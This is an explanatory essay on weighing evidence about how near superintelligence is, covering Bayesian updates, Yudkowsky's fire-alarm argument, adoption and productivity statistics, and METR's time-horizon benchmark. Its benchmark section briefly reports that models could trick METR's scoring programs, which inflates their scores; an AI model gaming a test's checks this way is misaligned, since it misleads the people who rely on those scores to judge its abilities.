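"Extraordinary evidence" can also look ordinary. Evidence is strong when it would be very surprising if the claim were false. Before a lottery draw, a particular combination may have a one in 14 million chance of winning. People still believe the newspaper when it reports that combination the next morning, because it would be very unlikely to print those exact numbers if they had not been drawn.

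The maxim applies most strongly to Williams's third claim, that transformation is imminent, because no technology has ever changed the whole world within a few years. It applies less strongly to the claim that AI will automate AI research, because machines have taken over skilled work many times before.

### How far an ordinary product should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 12% means odds of 12 to 88. The rule is:

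odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Raising a probability from 12% to 50% takes a ratio of about 7, and raising it from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99.

Suppose the AI products on sale look ordinary, in that they draft, summarise and write code while people still do most jobs. If superintelligence is more than ten years away, products like these are very likely, say 95%. The other 5% allows for spectacular products that still don't lead to superintelligence within ten years. If superintelligence is near, suppose ordinary products are 80% likely. The likelihood ratio is then 80/95, or about 0.84, which lowers the estimate from 12% to about 10%.

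Picturing 1,000 possible worlds may make the calculation easier to follow. Superintelligence is near in 120 of them, and 96 of those have ordinary products. It is not near in the other 880, and 836 of those have ordinary products. An observer who sees ordinary products is in one of 932 worlds (96 + 836), and superintelligence is near in 96 of them, or about 10%.

Someone who thinks ordinary products would be surprising if superintelligence were near might put the probability of seeing them in that case at 30% instead of 80%. Then only 36 of the 120 worlds remain, and the estimate falls to 36 out of 872, or about 4%.

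| Starting probability | After seeing ordinary products, if they are 80% likely when superintelligence is near | After seeing them, if they are 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 12% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 46% | 24% |

Nearly everyone can accept 95% for the second number, so people who argue about ordinary products are arguing about the first number, whether or not they realize it. Béchard's question about Copilot and spreadsheets hardly matters if the first number is 80%, but it is a serious objection if that number is 30%.

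There are good arguments for a low starting probability. Companies make money by selling what their models can do, so a company on the way to superintelligence should already be selling astonishing products. Narayanan and Kapoor's view about feedback also supports a low one. If AI can become generally capable only by learning from real use, companies would have to deploy it throughout the economy first, and people would notice.

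The *AI 2027* team would choose a high number, because in their scenario the decisive progress happens inside a company that keeps its best models to itself. Each camp's number follows from its views about how AI research works, so examining the products more closely will not settle which number is right.

The strength of this evidence also depends on what "near" means. Ordinary products would be quite surprising if superintelligence were one year away, but expected if it were nine years away, since ChatGPT did not exist nine years ago. Suppose the 12% is spread evenly over ten years, and ordinary products are 30% likely if superintelligence comes in the first two years and 95% likely if it comes in the other eight. They are then 82% likely if superintelligence comes at any point in the ten years. After seeing ordinary products, the observer should cut the chance for the first two years from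 2.4% to about 0.8%, while the chance for the following eight stays at almost 10%.

Ordinary products seem to be evidence against superintelligence next year, but only very weak evidence about 2034. Ten dull chatbots built on similar models count as one piece of evidence, so multiplying the odds by 0.84 for each of them would wrongly lower the probability to about 2%.

### The missing fire alarm

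In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses historical examples to support a high starting probability, and argues that AGI will look far away to almost everyone until it is very close.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person looked to the others for signs of danger and saw people who seemed calm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but Yudkowsky thinks an alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that leaving won't look foolish.

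Yudkowsky expects ambiguous signs before AGI arrives, but no clear signal that it is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men were among the people closest to the problem. People further from the work had even less chance of predicting the result, because the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts are not on that team.

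Yudkowsky admits that people also said "50 years" when the invention really was 50 years away. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is near or far off. An expert's sense that AGI is far off therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should barely change the starting probability.

The essay also recounts a conference at which famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very distant. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, an AI system scored about 70% on the schemas. The prediction still stood, but researchers who hesitate to say what AI won't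 do in two years have little basis for confidence that AGI is more than thirty years away.

The argument is a limited guide to probability. Flight and fission were chosen as examples because they were surprises, so they show that experts can miss an invention that is two or three years away, but not how often they do. Fermi's work also became a military secret, whereas AI companies sell models not far behind their best, so outsiders should see more than the public saw before Hiroshima. And if AGI would look distant whether or not it was near, its looking distant is no evidence that it is near. The essay is therefore a reason not to lower the estimate much, but not a reason to raise it.

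Grace (2021) disputes the psychology. Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Britain burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually escape danger because evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. An observer should correct for the resulting bias towards calm, but need not assume that the evidence will look the same until the end.

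Events since then have supported parts of both accounts. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, so there have been many more warning signs than the essay suggested. Public concern about AI also rose sharply in 2023 without any single event that everyone accepted as proof, much as Grace would expect. But Yudkowsky was right that people would still be able to dispute what the signs meant. AI has proved the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, and well-informed people still disagree about whether superintelligence is three years away or fifty.

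### Whether the prediction is always a few years off

In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, headed *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader replied that AI had the opposite problem from flight, because it had been ten years away since before the reader was born. The complaint is still common. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the future imagined by those who forecast imminent AGI "keeps failing to materialize".

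*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through an example that helps in judging how much a few uneventful years should count. There is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely. Someone opens four drawers and finds nothing. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%, because only one drawer is left.

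*Hope Function*, a short post on LessWrong, points out that checking each year for the arrival of AI is the same problem. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly at 5% a year. If three years pass without it, 15 of 100 possible worlds are ruled out. Superintelligence arrives within the remaining seven years in 35 of the 85 worlds left, so the forecaster should now put the chance at 41%. The chance for the next year alone has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.9%.

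Three quiet years should therefore lower the forecast by nine percentage points, which is noticeable but far from enough to refute it. After nine quiet years, the forecast should be down to 9%. Someone who still gave a 50% chance for the one remaining year would be ignoring the evidence.

Unlike the desk, which has a last drawer, a forecast may have no final year. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within the next ten years is 12.3% today and would be 11.9% after three more failures, so a forecaster could keep saying "about 12% in the next ten years" for a long time without making a mistake. The better model depends on the reasons behind the forecast. The desk, with only a few drawers, fits someone who expects superintelligence because computing power is growing quickly and who thinks that growth must slow around 2030. Their confidence should drop quickly if 2030 passes without superintelligence.

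Confident short-term predictions should lose much more credibility when they fail. If one forecaster gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving within three years, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't arrive, the second forecaster gave nine times as much probability to the actual outcome. If both make the same forecasts for the next three years and it still doesn't arrive, the ratio grows to 81 to 1, and the first forecaster's predictions should then get little weight.

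People who make the complaint also tend to lump all forecasters together. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His prediction was badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust predictions made the way he made them. It counts for less against someone who reasons from measurements of current models. A fair critic would check what a particular forecaster predicted, with what probability and by what date. Kokotajlo's dates, for example, have moved in both directions. As for Mock's complaint, forecasts can also be too slow, as the two camps' shared forecast about scientific discovery was in mathematics.

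### Mistakes in judging from personal use

Most people will form their view of AI from using it. That experience is evidence, but it is easy to misread.

Many people judge AI by a free or old version of a product. Free versions often run smaller models, allow less time for each answer and leave out tools, so the best model might correctly answer a question that a free version gets wrong. Even careful people make the mistake of relying on an old test. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski describes discussing category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a language model. The model explained the textbook material well but made basic errors as soon as a question was slightly new. Demski admits to not having repeated the test with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by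 step before answering and might well do better.

Impressions go out of date quickly. According to METR figures that Williams cites, the length of certain software tasks that the best models can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, a year-old impression is of a model whose longest tasks were between an eighth and a sixteenth as long as those the best models can complete now. Before drawing a conclusion, an observer should at least note which model they used, when, and with what settings. Someone who last used a free model many months ago has learned very little from it about the current state of AI.

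Another mistake is to generalise from one striking failure. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of AI struggling to play Pokémon in July 2025. AI had struggled to write coherent text in 2019, and that problem did not take 20 years to solve, so the trouble with Pokémon did not show that superintelligence was far away. By late 2026 Claude had helped to set the Pokémon Blue record that Zhou reported. Optimising a run with special software is different from playing the game unaided, but the 2025 failure was still a poor guide to later progress.

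Generalising from successes is no safer. Yudkowsky and Soares list obstacles that researchers have overcome, such as recognising pictures and winning at Go, and conclude that researchers will probably overcome the next ones too. But such a list can't show how many obstacles remain. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies the step from "AI can now do many new things" to "AI will soon do truly original things".

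Demski first answered that successive models had gone from writing like a schoolchild to writing like a graduate student, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learned from text people had written, which could easily limit them to human ability. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated, and offered a better one. Companies had begun to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models could learn from their own successful attempts as well as from human writing. The proofs of 2026 suggest that Demski was right about mathematics, but they don't show that the same method works where no computer can check the answer.

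The last mistake is to redefine intelligence after each advance so that whatever AI has just done no longer counts. People once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many decided that chess had never required intelligence. If people change the definition automatically after each advance, no evidence can change their minds.

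Yudkowsky nevertheless defends part of the habit. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive feats will tend to be those that were easier than they looked. Deep Blue's methods worked for little besides chess, so its success was mostly evidence about chess. In 2003 an undergraduate's program of about 960 lines scored above the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. The sensible conclusion was that IQ tests were the wrong way to measure machines, not that the program was cleverer than most people.

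How a machine achieved a result matters, and so does whether the same method works elsewhere. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, more seriously than the chess computer Deep Blue because AlphaGo relied on fairly general techniques. Its successor, AlphaZero, soon mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. By this standard, the results of 2026 are harder to dismiss, because Claude was not built for number theory and people use it every day to write code, letters and slides.

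## Read adoption, revenue and productivity figures

Surveys and national statistics cover millions of people, so they should be a better guide to how fast AI is changing the economy than one person's experience with a few products and tasks. But they are easy to misread. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of AI use in 2025 that range from 18% of businesses to 88% of organisations, largely because the researchers counted different things.

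### Four figures to keep apart

Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a recipe has tried AI, and a firm where one employee drafts letters with it usually counts as an adopter. Neither shows how much of the work AI does, and people can use AI heavily without producing more. An observer therefore needs separate figures for individual use, firm adoption, hours of use and output. Yotzov and colleagues provide figures for individuals and for hours of use. The best source for firms is a US Census Bureau survey, which Kent Applied charts in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The best source for output is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

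| Measure | Latest figure | Date | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have tried AI | About 50% of individuals | Several surveys, 2024 to early 2026 | Any personal use, about half of it for work |
| Firms that report any use | 24.6% of US businesses | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Use in any business function in the previous two weeks |
| Depth of use | 1.8 hours a week per US worker | December 2025 | Time spent actively using generative AI on the job, with non-users as zero |
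| Measured output | Up 2.4% in a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Output per hour worked in US businesses outside farming |

Estimates of AI use can differ widely for the same country and month. In November 2025, 78% of US firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI, against 17.3% in the Census Bureau's. The executives in the first survey could count robots, driverless vehicles and machine learning for data processing, while the Census question covered only the previous two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues also gave firms with more employees more weight, which raises the figure because big firms use AI more. Their 78% is therefore roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere. In the Census data charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 23.8% of those with 20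 to 49.

Trends need the same care, because survey questions change. The Census figure jumped from about 10% to about 18% in late 2025, but Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Bureau had just broadened its question from the use of AI in producing goods and services to its use in any business function. The wording has stayed the same since then, and the figure has risen from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year. Willison also recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large companies losing interest in AI, but the newer series shows their use rising steadily.

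AI companies' revenue shows that customers will pay, which survey answers can't show. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, whose customers may buy new software earlier than most businesses.

But revenue depends on price as well as use. If an AI company's sales double while its price per request halves, customers are making four times as many requests. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks fierce competition is pushing prices down (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). Revenue can also grow faster than the benefits to customers, because firms buy AI hoping it will pay off. In early 2026 Slok saw no sign of AI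 in profit margins outside the seven biggest technology companies.

### What 6,000 executives reported

The best evidence on what firms think AI has done for them is a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026 and updated in March. Between November 2025 and January 2026, three central banks and an Australian university asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Most respondents were chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers. Staff recruited the US and British respondents by telephone and did not pay them, which discourages impostors. The sales and hiring forecasts these executives made for their own firms in earlier rounds matched actual results well.

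On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI, and 41% used language models to generate text. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% didn't use it at all, and only 7% used it for more than five hours.

The researchers then asked how AI had changed employment and productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on productivity. The other answers were ranges, such as an increase of less than 5%. The researchers converted each range to a single number and calculated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years.

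Executives who answered "no effect" probably meant that they hadn't noticed one. Sales per employee go up and down with prices, demand and staff turnover, so an executive whose sales grew by 6% can't tell whether AI contributed a third of a percentage point. The answers also describe the years up to January 2026, before most of that year's advances. Still, if AI had transformed many of these firms, their finance directors would have noticed.

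The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. US executives expected a larger productivity gain, about 2.3%. Even that is less than 1% a year, so the people who decide how firms will use AI were not planning for a transformation before 2029. Their forecasts are good evidence of those plans but much weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do. People who run hotels and building firms have no special knowledge of AI's future abilities, and those who think superintelligence is near expect most of these executives to be taken by surprise.

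### Use is getting deeper

Newer data come from the AI companies' own records, which show what people did rather than what they remember doing. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces. It measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so a count of adopters would have missed much of the growth.

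OpenAI employs three of the researchers and paid the other two as contractors. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, because a model that writes longer answers will raise the count even if nobody gets more done. But a fourfold rise in nine months is too large to dismiss, and a survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI would miss it.

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people came away with explanations in 17% of Claude conversations, documents and reports in 15%, and guidance in 11%. Ordinary uses like these make people doubt the larger claims about AI. How much work people hand over depends heavily on the product. Someone writing a blog post in Claude's chat products typically goes back and forth with it 13 times, but the same job in Claude Code typically takes a single human prompt.

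Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, of whom 86% said AI had made them faster. They are not typical workers, since about 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Their answers still contrast with those of the executives, nearly nine in ten of whom see no change in sales per employee. Both groups could be right, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Jobs

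The employment figures contain hints of an effect but no clear break. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had decreased employment and 95.7% saw no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

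Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a gloomier estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The two groups, which study work, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. They think firms are hiring fewer people rather than laying off workers. That could be consistent with the Census answers, because a firm that would have grown without AI but stayed the same size with it might well report no change.

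But the researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and that September only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI. So AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have added to it since.

Call centres are a better test, because chatbots are best at answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. Revelio Labs also finds that call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to move with other office employment, but since ChatGPT's launch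 it has stalled or declined while other office employment has kept growing.

Revelio Labs' figures are some of the best evidence that AI is already replacing workers, although they don't rule out other causes, and the trend may not hold everywhere. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast, and quotes Slok's view that AI is fuelling the expansion. Even the decline in Revelio Labs' figures is about 2% a year, a familiar pace for a technology replacing labour, in an occupation that looked easy to automate.

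### Why a capable tool can be hard to see in the totals

Suppose 40% of workers use AI, and it saves each of them 5% of their hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. They turn half of that time into extra output. The rest goes on longer breaks, or on work that doesn't lead to more sales. Then:

extra output = 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

Millions of people would notice the two hours, but spread over three years the gain would add only a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates aren't that precise. It published its early estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2026 under the title *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then revised the figure to 2.4%, a change about as large as the effect an observer would be looking for.

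The gain in output depends on how many workers use AI, how much time it saves them, and how much of that time they use productively. If 80% of workers saved 30% of their hours and used all of that time productively, output would rise by 24%, which would be obvious without careful statistics. None of these inputs measures the most difficult thing the AI can do. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still add only 1% to output if people mainly used it to save two hours of paperwork.

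The assumption that half disappears has some basis, since people often keep the time they save. Rogelberg describes a Stanford-led study of internet browsing in 200,000 US households, which found that generative AI made online chores such as travel planning 76% to 176% more efficient. People spent the saved time with friends or watching television. They may well be better off, but hardly any of that benefit shows up in productivity figures.

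Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. US productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, then by only 1.1% a year, even as businesses were buying computers. In 1987 the Nobel laureate Robert Solow wrote, in a remark that became known as *Solow's paradox*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains came later, with faster growth from 1995 to 2005.

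In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation based on electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners built upwards and packed the machines close to the shaft. When electricity came, many of them replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others.

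That meant new buildings and new habits, and owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked. In 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison's first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew quickly over the next decade. On this account, asking a chatbot to draft the same report for the same weekly meeting is like attaching an electric motor to the old shaft.

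Productivity statistics can understate a firm's progress while it reorganizes around AI and overstate it afterward. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. For example, a firm might have 100 employees who each make 100 units a year. One year, five of them stop making units to redesign the work around AI. The firm sells 9,500 units instead of 10,000, so its measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics leave out the value of the redesign. The next year, all 100 employees make 110 units each. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, but the real improvement is 10%. A graph of the measured figures dips before it climbs, a little like the letter J.

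Slok describes the curve as a slowdown followed by an exponential surge, but the mechanism supports only a delay and then a period of catching up. The curve can also be used to excuse poor results, because a technology that will never pay off has the same costs in its early years. An observer can look for the hidden investment to tell the two cases apart. Firms that are redesigning jobs and retraining staff may be in the slowdown, while firms whose managers use AI for an hour and a half a week have mostly not reached it.

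Some economists think AI has started to raise productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and credited firms that had begun to benefit from their investment in AI. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly growth is volatile and the estimates get revised; the first one for that quarter was 3.6%. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, which is higher than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. AI may explain part of the improvement, but so far it has at most returned US productivity growth to its long-run average.

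### Whether very capable AI would spread faster

Electricity took about forty years to reach half of factory power. The main dispute about transformation is whether much better AI would take anywhere near that long, and both sides can cite current figures in support.

People who expect AI to spread slowly point first to safety rules and liability, which could delay it in medicine or law much as safety delayed self-driving cars. Companies are also slow to reorganise. Chatterji and colleagues compared US public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise with those that hadn't. The typical adopter had 2,934 employees, against 424 for the others, and adopters had usually spent more in earlier years on research and on running the organisation. Perhaps AI spreads first to firms that already know how to change, and will be harder to introduce in the rest.

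Even a firm eager to use AI can run short of human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Anthropic has more reason than almost any other firm to use AI, and by August 2026 its AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, but employees could not keep up with the agents. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week.

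Each of these points has a good answer. Most offices need no new buildings or wiring for AI, since it runs on computers and internet connections they already have. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of adopters at once, regardless of when they had started. If learning to reorganise were the main limit, newer customers should have lagged behind older ones. The simultaneous jump looks more like a response to something that changed for everyone, such as better models.

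Cautious sectors are not always the last to adopt AI. In the Census survey, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI by early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. A clinic that uses AI only to write appointment letters would count, so the figure is weak evidence of AI use in diagnosis or treatment. It does show that businesses can still adopt AI when their riskiest tasks are strictly regulated.

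The most important argument for a fast spread is that AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption. Unlike a motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI system as good as a top engineer and a top manager could connect itself to a firm's old databases, rewrite the procedures, train the staff and prepare the evidence a regulator wants. It could also fit into an existing job as a new employee does, so the firm would have less to reorganise. If established firms still refused to adopt it, new ones could build themselves around AI from the start and undercut them.

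Anthropic's experience supports some of this. Its employees have built tools to monitor their agents because the agents produce so much output, and better AI could do more of the reading. But somebody has to decide when to trust an AI to check another AI. A more capable system can't simply approve itself for that job, and customers, courts and voters may take years to approve it.

The argument that AI will remove obstacles to its own adoption is strong for technical barriers and much weaker for barriers that exist because people want to stay in charge. Very capable AI would probably spread through software, marketing and back-office work far faster than electricity spread through factories. It seems likely to spread more slowly where the law requires a human signature or the work needs machinery that nobody has built yet. The pace across the whole economy would then depend on how much of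 it remained in these slower areas. Today's adoption figures can't show how much that would be, because no firm has yet had the chance to adopt AI this capable.

### What the figures can test

These statistics are best suited to testing Williams's third claim, imminent transformation, which would show up in growth, employment and hours of use. If output per hour were still growing by about 2% a year long after AI could do most office jobs, that would strongly support the normal-technology view, while growth of 10% a year would count heavily against it. For now, the figures show that no transformation is under way, which hardly anyone disputes.

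Adoption, revenue and productivity figures are a poor guide to how close superintelligence is, because output depends on both how capable AI is and how widely people use it. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, the user enters a separate guess for each. Working backwards from growth to capability is much harder, because modest AI in every office could produce the same total as brilliant AI in a few. A productivity boom would not prove much either, since computers helped cause one in the 1990s, when superintelligence was still decades away.

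AI research is also a tiny part of the economy. Suppose AI made 10,000 AI researchers ten times as productive, which would be strong evidence that superintelligence is near. If each researcher produced as much as an average worker before the speed-up, national output would rise by about 0.06%, since the United States has roughly 160 million workers. If each produced ten times as much as an average worker, the rise would be about 0.6%, still less than the gain from saving two-fifths of the workforce two hours a week.

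## Compare benchmark scores with performance on real work

Unlike economic statistics, benchmark scores don't depend on how widely people use AI, because every model attempts the same tasks whether or not anyone would pay for the answers. But researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and those may also be the easiest tasks for AI.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a benchmark. The instructions contain everything the model needs, and a program checks within seconds whether the fix works. A programmer with the same bug at work may also have to do things the benchmark doesn't test, such as finding out who reported the bug, guessing what that customer wanted, and writing code that colleagues can maintain.

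Automatic grading also lets companies train models on the same kind of task by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Automatically graded benchmarks therefore test the kind of work at which AI improves fastest. If a company also trains a model on problems that closely resemble the test, the score will overstate the model's ability even at that kind of work.

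Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. Researchers who run hundreds of tasks usually limit the time and money for each one, while a company that badly wants an answer can let a model work for days. Some tasks are faulty. METR, which evaluates AI models, revised its collection of 170 tasks in January 2026. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily trick the scoring program. Confusing descriptions make scores too low, although a model that tricks the scoring program gets a score that is too high.

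The software around a model, which gives it tools and manages each step, also affects the score. ARC-AGI-3, the reasoning test mentioned earlier, consists of puzzles that resemble small video games without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with an adapted setup, but 70.3% with the standard one, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. The standard scores are a fairer way to compare the two models, though the 100% is better evidence of what Astra can do when someone puts effort into its setup.

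A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. With the adapted setup, models saturated ARC-AGI-3 within eight months. That is impressively fast, but it does not by itself show that AI has mastered reasoning in general. That conclusion also depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability people think it measures.

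Construct validity can depend on who takes the test. A spelling test may be a fair guide to how well schoolchildren write, because children who spell well have usually read a lot. It has no construct validity for a spell-checker, which would get full marks but couldn't write a sentence. An AI benchmark can fail in the same way if people need a broad skill to pass it but a model can pass with a narrow one.

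Even a valid test may not show how much better one model is than another. As the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, scores mostly rank models. A rise from 60% to 70% could be a small advance or a large one, depending on how hard the extra tasks were. Judging the pace of AI progress requires a scale with meaningful units.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

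METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on this measure. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

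METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

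Next, a model attempts every task, usually six times. A program scores the attempts, and staff check for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to 20. The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S-shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. In a form equivalent to the formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it is:

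chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (reported by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong). Those two numbers give a β of about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

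| Human working time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same model could therefore have a time horizon of over two hours or of half a minute, depending on how often it has to succeed. METR does not report the 99% figure, because measuring it properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

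A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the odds vary widely between tasks. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure will therefore often produce the same failure.

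METR also stresses that its experts start each task without context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work, even in software.

### What a longer horizon means

METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models had not changed, so a horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the model.

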